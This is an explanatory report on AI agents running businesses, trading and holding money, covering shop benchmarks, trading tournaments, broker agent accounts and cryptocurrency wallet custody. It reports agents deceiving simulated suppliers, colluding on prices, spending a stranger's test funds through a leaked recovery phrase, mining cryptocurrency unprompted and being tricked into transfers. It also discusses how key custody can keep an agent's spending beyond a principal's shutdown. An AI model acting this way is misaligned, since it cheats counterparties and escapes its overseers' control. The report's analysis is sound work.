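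It usually has no competitors either. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, 27% less than it made alone, and Grok 4.7 lost about a quarter of its balance. Models have tried to limit such losses by fixing prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon charged less than that.

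Real customers were also much harder on the agents. Staff at AI companies enjoyed tricking them, and Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at every location. Both companies think the underlying problem is that developers train models to be helpful assistants. A model trained to please users will give a discount to anyone who asks nicely. Giving discounts too easily is probably the easiest of the recurring failures to fix, because customers can't negotiate with an ordinary checkout page, so an agent that sells through one has fewer chances to offer them.

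Newer models seem less gullible, but some now cheat suppliers. In Andon Labs' September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers and misrepresented terms already agreed with them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not reporting duplicate shipments. A simulated supplier can't sue the shop or warn other suppliers, so a real shop may be unable to earn or sustain part of the profit in the table above.

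Agents also lose track of stock, cash and their own decisions. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to unlock the door. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

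Agents can get simple sums wrong. In one message that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. Ordinary bookkeeping software would have calculated this correctly, and much of the improvement in Project Vend's second phase came from giving the agent such tools.

Some of these mistakes matter less online. An agent that uses a fulfilment warehouse doesn't need to know whether the building has a stove or who has the key. It still has to order the right goods in the right quantities, and it can't look at the shelves when the records are wrong.

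### One month's accounts

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop that ships 100 orders a month at $30 each through a hired warehouse. In the table below, only the model's cost draws on a real test, Vending-Bench 2. A run of that test produces 60 to 100 million output tokens per simulated year, or about 6.7 million a month at the midpoint. The cost assumes a price of $25 per million output tokens and leaves out the text that the model reads. The last column shows the same month if the agent gives every customer 10% off and the number of orders stays the same.

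| | Full price | 10% off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3,000 | $2,700 |
| Cost of goods | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Warehouse and shipping | −$700 | −$700 |
| Card fees (2.9% plus $0.30 an order) | −$117 | −$108 |
| Refunds on four orders | −$120 | −$108 |
| Advertising | −$300 | −$300 |
| Shop software | −$40 | −$40 |
| Left before paying for the model | $223 | −$56 |
| Model | −$167 | −$167 |
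| **Profit** | **$56** | **−$223** |

The shop sells its goods for twice what it pays for them, but the model's bill uses up three-quarters of what is left after other costs. Two hours of a principal's time at $30 an hour would wipe out the profit, and so would a more expensive model. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions in Vending-Bench 2 price output at $100 per million tokens. At that price the model would cost $667 a month, and the shop would lose $444 even if it gave no discounts.

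More sales would help, because much of the agent's work, such as checking prices and planning, doesn't grow with each order. Each order leaves $5.63 after goods, shipping, card fees and refunds. The shop would break even at about 90 orders a month with the cheaper model and 179 with the more expensive one, if it could find the extra customers without spending more on advertising.

If the agent instead sells a $30 digital product with the same refund rate, it has no goods to buy or ship, so each order leaves $27.63. The shop then needs only 19 orders a month, or 37 with the expensive model.

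### Nothing to ship and nobody buying

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a new test, has AI models think up their own businesses, launch them on the real internet and compete to make the most profit. This is much closer than running a café to what an agent with no body would do. The businesses include Translated by Tomorrow, Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up.

The models evidently managed to build websites and open for business, but all 15 sites in the early results have lost money. Ten sites made no sales, and the other five made 12 between them. The losses range from $18 to $503 and total $2,742, an average of $183 per site.

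These sites are very new, and many websites started by people also go weeks without a sale. But better models won't necessarily solve a new shop's lack of reputation and regular customers, since every competitor can use them too. Project Vend avoided this problem because its customers worked in the same building. The café had passers-by and press coverage that few later AI-run businesses will get.

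### Who held the leases and accounts

Andon Labs signed the three-year lease on Andon Market, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. The company also employs the staff (Fortune, 2026), although Luna chose them. Luna spends through the company's credit card, so the account behind the card also belongs to the company.

Andon Labs sent the agent Mona the lease for a café in Stockholm, and Mona worked out that the café needed a food business registration and the landlord's approval. An agent can fill in the registration forms, but it isn't a legal person, so someone else must be the registered business and taxpayer. For the café, that is presumably Andon Labs or a subsidiary.

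Project Vend needed no commercial lease, because the fridges stood in Anthropic's offices. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app whose accounts belong to people and businesses, and Claudius never had access to its own payment interface. Anthropic doesn't say who held the account or who handled sales tax, but in each case it must have been one of the two companies or somebody acting for them.

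In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering Pion, the system it uses to run these businesses, to other people through a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and access to banking, so customers can have them run a company day to day. The company must already exist, and its owner takes the profits and is left with the debts.

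## Trading in financial markets

A trader doesn't have to find customers, because a large market nearly always has someone willing to take the other side of an order. AI agents can now place orders in ordinary brokerage accounts, and some have made money for a few weeks. But the published live tests are too short to show that language models can beat the market, and a small account earns too little to pay for the model that runs it.

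### What a trading agent needs

A trading agent needs capital, data, an order interface, and an account with an exchange or with a broker, a firm that passes orders on to the market. The data might be prices, news or company accounts, and the order interface is the set of commands the agent can give. *Trading with your agent*, from the US brokerage app Robinhood, lists the commands the app offered soon after it opened to agents. An agent could fetch live prices for up to 20 shares at a time, check how much money it had, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel a real order.

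In theory, trading is ideal work for software. The agent has no client to persuade and no goods to ship, and it can watch many markets day and night. It also sees its profit or loss as soon as it closes a trade, whereas a freelancer may wait weeks for a client to accept the work.

An agent can learn little about its skill from a quick result. Someone who picks stocks at random also makes money on a large fraction of trades, and the party on the other side of an order may know more than the agent.

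### Why prices leave so little profit

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Prices must therefore be wrong by enough to reward the people who do the research. They can't stay much more wrong than that, because bigger profits would attract more researchers, whose trades would correct the prices.

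In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some traders pay a fixed cost to learn about a share's value, and the rest try to infer it from the price. Random buying and selling keeps the price from revealing everything the informed traders know. Traders switch to whichever group is doing better until the informed traders' extra profit, adjusted for risk, just covers what they paid for the information.

As a simplified example, suppose a mispriced share offers $5,000 of profit and finding it costs each trader $1,000. Traders will keep joining until five of them get $1,000 each, which only covers their costs. If AI cuts the cost of the research to $100, traders can keep joining until 50 of them get $100 each, which again only covers their costs. Cheap research helps an agent only while its rivals' research is worse or more expensive, and anyone can subscribe to a publicly available model.

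Each trade also costs money in fees and the spread, the gap between the prices at which others will sell and buy. If these cost 0.05% on each purchase and each sale, an agent whose choices were no better than chance would lose 22% of its money in a year by buying and selling its whole portfolio once every trading day. If it borrowed to make its positions five times as large, it would lose 71%.

An agent can't escape this competition by being quick, because some firms rent space for their computers in the same building as the exchange's own computers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied races on the London Stock Exchange to trade at a price that had just gone out of date. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than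 80% of the wins and losses.

A language model usually takes seconds to answer. It could write a conventional program that reacts much faster, but the program would still need a computer beside the exchange and would compete with the same six firms. An agent probably has a better chance with questions where a few minutes make no difference, such as whether a small company's sales will disappoint or whether a bill will pass.

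### How much of its money to stake

Even an agent that predicts better than the market can lose its money by staking too much at a time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what stake makes capital grow fastest over a long series of bets:

f = p − (1 − p) / b

Here f is the share of capital to stake, p is the probability of winning, and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. If the bet loses, the whole stake is gone.

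This formula suits prediction market contracts, which pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 50 cents, a win doubles the stake, so b is 1. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 55% should stake 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10% of its capital.

Suppose the agent starts with $10,000 and wins 55 of its first 100 bets, as expected. If it stakes 10% of its balance each time, it ends with about $16,500. If it stakes 20%, it ends with $9,860, a small loss. If it stakes 30%, it ends with only $1,980, even though it won more often than the market's odds implied.

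Overconfidence has the same effect. If the true chance is 52%, the right stake is 4%. An agent that believes the chance is 55% and stakes 10% would have about $9,040 left after winning 52 of 100 bets. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake half the amount the formula gives, or less.

### Why $100 million is harder to invest than $10,000

A large purchase pushes up the price that the buyer has to pay. Researchers have found a similar pattern in shares, futures and Bitcoin, known as the square-root rule:

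I = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

I is the percentage by which the order moves the price, and σ is the asset's daily volatility, or its typical daily price change. Q is the size of the order, V is the total amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant that is usually close to 1. An order 10,000 times as large moves the price 100 times as far.

The table covers an agent whose trades gain 0.5% on average before costs, in a share with a daily volatility of 2% and $1 billion of trading a day. This strategy is exceptionally good: at one trade a day, it would more than triple a small account in a year. The average price the agent pays rises by about two-thirds of I, because the first part of the order goes through before the price has moved far. The table assumes that selling costs as much as buying, sets Y to 1 and ignores fees.

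| Money in the trade | Cost of moving the price, in and out | Average result | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | +0.49% | $49 |
| $1 million | 0.08% | +0.42% | $4,157 |
| $15.6 million | 0.33% | +0.17% | $26,000 |
| $100 million | 0.84% | −0.34% | −$343,000 |

If the agent reinvests its profits and keeps gaining 0.49% a trade, it doubles $10,000 in about 142 trades. The most it can make on this share is about $26,000 a trade, with $15.6 million. With larger sums its profit shrinks, and above about $35 million it makes none. With $100 million, the same predictions lose money.

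Trading more slowly doesn't help much under this rule. If the agent spreads its order over four days, four times as much trading takes place, which halves the square root, but volatility is twice as high over four days as over one day, which cancels the gain. Splitting $100 million among ten such shares would restore a profit only if the agent had ten equally good ideas at once.

The rule favours small agents in one way. Large funds have little reason to look for opportunities that can absorb only a few thousand dollars, so such opportunities may last longer. But the returns on a small account also have to cover the cost of running the model. At a more ordinary return of 10% a year, $10,000 earns $1,000, about half of what the cheaper model cost to run in the online shop example.

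### Alpha Arena

The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the AI research lab Nof1. In its first season, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange that requires a funded wallet instead of a brokerage account. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders take positions larger than their capital. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models worked only from numerical data and no human intervened.

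The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances, which came from Nof1's founder:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

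Together, the models turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of 30%. According to ForkLog, the tournament's website showed larger losses. Bitcoin began and ended the period at around $107,000, so someone who held it would have roughly broken even. Losses this large in 16 days suggest that most of the models staked far more than the Kelly rule allows. GPT-5 would have needed a 142% gain to get back to $10,000.

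Qwen's 22% return could easily have been luck. The six returns had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six equally skilled traders had results that varied this much, the best would finish about 44 points above their average by luck. Qwen finished 52 points above the average of the six returns.

The next season, 1.5, moved to US shares. According to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research project, eight models started with $10,000 each and traded on their own from 20 November to 3 December 2025. The website Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 won with a return of 12.11% and that most models lost money. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 3% to 5% over the same period, depending on which day's closing price is the starting point.

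Aigazine's figures aren't entirely consistent, but they show that the only two models that made money in the first season each lost about 40% in this one. Shortly after it ended, Qwen3 Max had $5,953 and DeepSeek had $5,940. The markets were different, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Still, Qwen would probably have done better this season if its earlier win had reflected general trading skill.

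### Longer tests with more models

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a six-week live test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It gave the models no strategy to follow. Qwen came first again, gaining nearly 10%, while DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%. Claude also lost substantially, and GPT roughly broke even. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, but models that traded more didn't reliably earn more.

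Six weeks is still too short to identify a good trader. At least ten models took part, and the best of ten traders with no skill would on average gain about 10% in six weeks, almost exactly what Qwen achieved. This assumes that their results are independent and that each portfolio has a volatility of 20% a year, which is fairly ordinary for shares.

Researchers could get much longer records by testing models on past prices, but a model's training data may cover the same period, so it could "predict" a crash that the data already described. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) avoids this by supplying prices, news and social media signals in real time. It tested 21 models for 50 days on US shares and on the prediction market Polymarket, and had them divide their money among several assets. Models that people rated highly in chat comparisons weren't necessarily better traders.

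*When Agents Trade* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding from live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies that agents based on language models can trade profitably and often beat a simple strategy of buying and holding. One of its agents, HedgeFundAgent, gained 39.66% on Ethereum in one set-up, but also lost money on Bitcoin. Another, TradeAgent, lost 38.72% on Tesla shares when it used GPT-4.1 but gained 21.91% when it used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

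A gap of 60 percentage points between two models using the same trading program on the same share could mean that the choice of model matters a lot, or that a few lucky or unlucky trades decided the result. The benchmark combines several agents with several models and assets, so some combinations would do well even if none had any skill.

A good record also has to be long to rule out luck. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the yearly volatility. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be happy with, needs about four years before its average return is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for statistical significance. A model would have needed a ratio above 9 to reach that threshold in the 16 days of Alpha Arena's first season.

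Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* says that several agents have beaten the market and cites a January 2026 draft, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, as an example. This result deserves attention, but people who lose money on AI trading are less likely to publish their results, so the published record may make agents look better than they are. The other tests may have the opposite problem, since the best models available in December 2026 may well trade better than the older ones they used.

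### Accounts for agents at Robinhood

AI agents' orders can appeal to brokers even if the agents don't beat the market. In May 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agent can trade only with money the customer puts into this account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes the account as a self-directed individual account, so the customer is always a person. That person must already have a main investing account in good standing. The agent therefore uses a kind of delegated credential to access the customer's money. It can also read the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts, so a badly secured agent could leak information about accounts it can't spend from.

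Robinhood lets AI agents trade without approval of each order, although its *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default. The company doesn't supervise outside agents, and its terms leave all the risk of their orders with the customer. According to The Decoder, FINRA, which regulates US brokers, named AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report. FINRA warned that agents could act without human approval or go beyond what a user intended, and that general-purpose agents often lack the expertise for complex financial tasks.

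By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, about one for every 400 Robinhood customers, according to the technology news site The Information. Most were experimenting. Some had agents compete with one another or with the customers themselves, and others apparently used agents mainly for research. At first the agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood soon added options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price.

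Robinhood doesn't charge commission on shares. It earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms, which pay for them because they expect to profit from the spread. These firms do best when an order doesn't signal that the price is about to move. If agents became good at predicting prices, their orders would be worth less to the firms, as The Information points out. The payments could become a useful measure of agents' skill, since firms that misjudge that skill lose money. In July, it was probably too early for the firms to judge it.

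### Accounts for agents at Coinbase

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a similar service in June 2026. An agent can use the customer's main account or a separate portfolio that holds only what the customer is willing to risk. The service offers a wider choice of assets than Robinhood's did at launch. According to Coinbase's documentation, agents can trade more than 900 pairs of cryptocurrencies and other currencies, eligible US shares, and futures.

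At launch, Coinbase promised that customers would soon be able to set exact limits. It introduced them on 11 November:

- A limit per order caps the value of any single order.
- A 24-hour limit caps the combined value of all orders over the previous 24 hours.
- A loss threshold stops the agent from trading once the portfolio has lost a set amount, until the customer turns trading back on. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) describes this control.

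Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, so an agent can't exceed them even if it ignores its instructions or someone tricks it. An order limit also works as a crude version of the Kelly rule, since it prevents an overconfident agent from staking everything at once. A customer can stop all new orders by setting the limit to zero.

Coinbase caps an agent's orders only if the customer sets a limit. It values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can end up costing more than the estimate. The limits also don't apply when an agent closes a position, which is sensible because stopping an agent from getting out of a bad trade could make the loss worse.

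In Coinbase's tests, weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as Ethereum priced in dollars instead of in the stablecoin USDC. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version would create. Coinbase's official plugin for ChatGPT, announced on 17 November, requires the customer to approve each order, while a separate connection lets agents trade without approval.

Whatever an agent earns on Coinbase stays in the customer's account. The agent can move money between the customer's own portfolios, but it has no tool for withdrawing cash or cryptocurrency. It can pay approved providers for data and research, up to 5 USDC at a time. The customer has to make any other transfer out of the account.

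## Holding money in a cryptocurrency wallet

An agent with a self-custody wallet can receive money and send it to any address on the network, unlike an agent that trades through a customer's Coinbase account. A wallet is therefore the closest an agent can get to having its own money. But in most set-ups somebody else can spend the money too, as in the best-known case of an AI agent getting rich.

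### From a random number to a payment

Software can make a wallet even without an internet connection. On Ethereum, a large blockchain that also runs programs, it works like this:

1. The software picks a random number 256 binary digits long. This is the private key.
2. It calculates a public key from the private key. The calculation is easy in this direction, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.
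3. It scrambles the public key with a standard formula and keeps the last 160 binary digits as the address. People send money to the address much as they would to an account number.

Many wallets start from a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 ordinary words, which software can use to rebuild all the keys. Nobody has to check whether an address is already taken, because there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible addresses. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need more than 10²⁸ years, on average, to find one that opens a particular address.

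To make a payment, the wallet creates a message with the recipient, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a sequence number. It then uses the private key to calculate a signature for that message. Anyone can check that the signature is valid without learning the key. If somebody changes $10 to $1,000, the signature no longer matches. The sequence number prevents the recipient from submitting the same payment twice.

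The Bitcoin network doesn't check who or what signed a message. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies might be combined, explains that owning a bitcoin means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The owner can then sign one bitcoin's worth of messages to other people.

Each transaction also costs a network fee. On Ethereum, the fee is the number of units of computation times a price per unit. A simple transfer takes 21,000 units, so at a billionth of an ether per unit, with ether at $2,400, it costs about five cents. *The Agent Economy* puts fees at fractions of a cent on "layer 2" networks, which process payments separately and record the results on a main blockchain. Unless a new agent's wallet can pay the fee in other tokens, somebody has to send it some of the network's own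 coin before it can move anything.

US law doesn't generally require people to get permission to hold cryptocurrency either. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which treats exchanges and administrators of virtual currencies as money transmitters but not people who hold and spend their own. Regulators have therefore concentrated on the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. FinCEN didn't write the guidance with AI agents in mind, and the survey raises the question of who would count as the operator if an agent ran a financial service.

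### Lost keys and leaked keys

Whoever holds a wallet's private key controls its money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, therefore calls the power to sign a "bearer asset", like a banknote. If the key leaks, the thief's signature is as valid as the agent's, and if the last copy is lost, nobody can ever spend the money. A company can cancel the password or access code it gave an agent, but nobody can cancel a private key, and nobody can undo a payment once the network has finalised it.

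In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had spent a stranger's ether on one of Ethereum's test networks without permission. The model needed the ether to put a program on the network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the model had run out of funds and used a publicly visible recovery phrase. Coins on a test network have no real value, so this did little harm, but the same kind of signature on the main network would have spent real money.

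Agents may lose or leak keys more easily than people do. A crash can erase an agent's notes, and a developer who deletes an old server may delete the only copy of the key. Agents also produce a lot of text, and if a key appears in a log or in a message to a company that runs the underlying model, anyone with access to that text can spend the money. If somebody copies the agent's whole machine, both copies can spend from the same balance.

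### Who else can spend the money

| Where the key is | Who can spend | What the agent can spend alone |
|---|---|---|
| In a file the agent can read | The agent and anyone else who can read the file | Everything |
| With a service provider | The provider, normally on instructions from the agent or principal | Whatever the provider allows |
| Split so that any two of three parties can sign | Any two of the three | Nothing |
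| With the agent, for a smart-contract account | The agent up to a limit, and the account's owner without one | The limit |
| Sealed in secure hardware | The program inside the hardware | Whatever the program allows |

The simplest option is to keep the key in a file on the agent's machine. The agent can then spend everything without asking, but so can anyone else who can read the file, including the principal who set up the machine, an intruder, and possibly the hosting company's staff.

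A service provider can keep the key instead and sign when the agent asks. Algithami describes one such provider, Turnkey, which signs inside secure hardware. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak it, but it can still request a foolish payment. Because the provider can refuse to sign, Marino and Juels count such wallets among the few points where somebody can control cryptocurrency payments.

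Several parties can also split a key. Suppose the key is 1,234 and any two of three parties should be able to rebuild it. Take the line y = 1,234 + 166x and give the parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1,400, 1,566 and 1,732. Any two of these points determine the line, so two parties can work back to x = 0 and get 1,234. One point alone is compatible with every possible key. (Real systems do similar arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a huge prime number. In threshold signing, the parties sign with their shares and never put the whole key together.)

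If the agent, the principal and a recovery company each hold one share, the agent can't spend alone, and the other two can spend without the agent. If only the agent and principal hold shares and both must sign, each can block the other, and the money is lost if either share disappears.

A smart-contract account gives the agent more freedom. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money. The Ethereum standard ERC-4337 lets the account's code set the rules for accepting transactions, so control doesn't have to depend on a single key. The account could, for example, let the agent's key pay up to $100 a day to approved suppliers and require the principal's key for everything else. If the account held $50,000 and the agent's key leaked, a thief could move at most $100 a day, and only to those suppliers, until the principal replaced the key.

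The blockchain itself enforces these limits, whereas Coinbase enforces its trading limits on its own servers. Allen and colleagues favour such limits because a bad reputation affects an agent only after the agent has done damage. They also suggest "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly starts spending much faster. Whoever can change the limits ultimately controls the money, but if nobody can change them, mistakes in them can't be fixed.

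The agent comes closest to exclusive control when its key is kept in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. If the program running there creates the key and never reveals it, even the principal can't copy it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes combining such an environment with a smart-contract wallet that checks for proof that the agent's transactions come from the right program.

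This set-up requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues note that the manufacturer might have kept a copy of the private key, and that attackers might find a way into the chip. The host can also switch off the machine, and if the key exists nowhere else, nobody can then move the money. If the sealed program uses a model on another company's servers to decide what to buy, that company can still influence or stop the spending.

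### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

*The Agent Economy* argues that agents "remain tools rather than participants" while they depend on human sponsors, and that blockchains can free them because anyone can create a key pair without approval. Agents can't use the courts, but a smart contract can hold a payment and release it when the other side proves it has done the work.

Allen and colleagues say it is a misconception in their field that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish between "intelligence autonomy", an agent's ability to act on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy", its ability to resist tampering and shutdown. A wallet improves neither. It lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, a form of automation that ordinary financial systems can also provide.

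Whether shutting down the server is enough depends on where the key is. Suppose a principal wants to stop an agent that controls $5,000:

- If the agent has a delegated card, the principal can cancel it, and the agent has no money even if it keeps running.
- If the key is in a file on the server, the principal can switch off the agent, copy the key and take the $5,000.
- If the key exists only in secure hardware, the principal can switch off the agent but may never recover the money.
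- If a second copy of the agent is running elsewhere with the same key, switching off the first doesn't stop the spending.

The survey is therefore right about agents that run on one known server, which probably includes nearly all agents today. It treats agents that nobody can shut down as a separate danger, citing Black and colleagues, who found that models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers but not the whole process. The models had particular difficulty with identity checks. Newer models may get further.

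The survey is also right that ordinary payments can be automated. Robinhood's agent accounts automate share trading, and companies call similar services "wallets". Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, launched wallets that let agents shop with their users' money, according to IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use* (2026). But a person must open a Robinhood account before an agent can use it, whereas an agent can create a self-custody wallet itself, even if no person or company would sponsor it.

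Allen and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that blockchain payments can be harder to censor and can treat agents' transactions the same as people's. So a wallet can replace the sponsor's bank account, but the agent still needs income, a server and a model. To meet the need for servers, *The Agent Economy* proposes separate markets where agents could rent computers with tokens instead of depending on cloud companies that expect a human's means of payment.

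Smart contracts can replace courts only for some kinds of work. A contract can check a mathematical proof that a calculation is correct, but it can't assess whether a logo looks good. Mao and colleagues describe a system that leaves such judgements to a separate "evaluator" agent. Both parties have to trust the evaluator, and an attacker who compromised it could decide who gets paid.

### Why a wallet might create new kinds of harm

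Marino and Juels think that cryptocurrency gives agents something new and dangerous. They argue that it creates three kinds of harm that agents with ordinary currency would not cause, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their example, somebody tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

"Autonomy" here means that the harm is hard to stop or reverse. Nobody may be able to remove the contract, so it could keep attracting victims after someone switches the agent off, and no bank can return their money. "Anonymity" means that blockchain addresses carry no names. Investigators might not be able to trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell whether an agent or a person ran it.

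"Automaticity" could help an agent recruit people. A smart contract can guarantee payment to anyone who meets its conditions, so helpers don't need to trust the agent or know that it is an AI. Marino and Juels worry that an agent could pay for crimes this way. It could also buy computing power from honest suppliers who don't know who the customer is.

Their paper includes several objections. Blockchains are public, which can make payments easier to trace, and users often have to identify themselves when they exchange tokens for ordinary money. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and Ethereum's users have reversed transactions at least once. Critics might also say that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, now committed by AI agents.

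Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own, and may seek money as a step towards some other goal. They mention that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that one of their agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

I think "categorically new" is too strong a description for anonymity, since human criminals already benefit from it. The argument is stronger for mistakes. People can also make irreversible payments by mistake, but an agent can make payments all day with nobody watching.

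The proposed remedies include spending limits, human co-signatures, reversible transactions and off switches for smart contracts. Most of these give someone else power over the agent's money, so an agent with such a wallet would be in much the same position as one with a delegated bank card.

### How Truth Terminal got rich

Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, is an AI system developed by Andy Ayrey that posts on X. On 9 July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

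In October, an anonymous person created GOAT, a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency) based on the bot's posts, and sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet. According to Index.vn, another user then encouraged the bot to discuss the coin. The bot started promoting GOAT, and the price soared as people bought it.

Neither the bot, Ayrey nor Andreessen developed GOAT, Unchained reports, though a popular version of the story had the bot creating a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That was the value of all the GOAT in existence. The bot had only about $300,000 of it, according to the blog amistrongeryet, or roughly 0.2%. Its wallet soon rose above $500,000, and later above $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT, according to IQ.wiki. Index.vn reports that the wallet reached about $40 million six months after Andreessen's gift, as other memecoins with an AI theme appeared.

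These figures are the number of tokens multiplied by their latest price. The bot might not have been able to sell its tokens for that much, because a large sale of a memecoin can make the price collapse.

A portfolio manager with a financial interest in GOAT told Unchained that the bot's posts provided constant marketing that would otherwise require paid promoters. The free tokens were in effect an advance payment for advertising, though nobody had agreed on a price or asked for particular posts. Other agents can't count on receiving tokens this way, because much of the attention came from the novelty of an AI promoting a cryptocurrency.

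Truth Terminal didn't control its fortune either. By the definition used here, Ayrey did, since he posted that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. According to Protos, he also admitted that the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

### $441,000 for a stranger's uncle

Lobstar Wilde had much more control over its money. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created the agent to turn $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's coin, into $1 million. He gave it a wallet on 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog. Two days later, somebody on X asked it for 4 SOL to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent instead sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a memecoin that shares its name. This was its entire memecoin holding, worth about $441,000 on paper, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*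 (2026).

Accounts of the cause differ. The OECD's entry says that the agent misinterpreted the request. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a misplaced decimal point or a problem with the interface. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) reports that a crash had erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet files intact. By this account, the agent could still spend the tokens, but when it found them it mistook them for a recent small purchase.

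The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The transfer was about 5% of all LOBSTAR, so there may not have been enough buyers for the recipient to sell everything near the quoted price. The price later rose about 32%, probably helped by the publicity. Lobstar Wilde posted that it had never laughed so hard, and went on giving tokens to users who completed tasks for it.

Other agents have lost money because people tricked them. According to Marino and Juels, an attacker got AIXBT, a popular agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, to send about $100,000 worth of ether. When Coinbase introduced a tool in February 2026 to "give any agent a wallet", the cryptocurrency critic Molly White responded with a mock instruction telling agents to transfer everything to her (*Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*).

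A smart-contract account could have made both losses much smaller. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had limited each transfer to 1% of its holdings of any token, the mistake would have cost about $4,400 on paper. A limit in dollars would be harder to enforce, because the contract would need a reliable price for a memecoin that hardly anyone trades.

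## Bank accounts, identity checks and legal ownership

Unlike a self-custody wallet, a bank account must belong to a named person or legally recognised organisation, so an AI agent can bank only through someone else's account. But in October 2026, four of the largest US financial firms announced that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money.

### What a US bank has to find out

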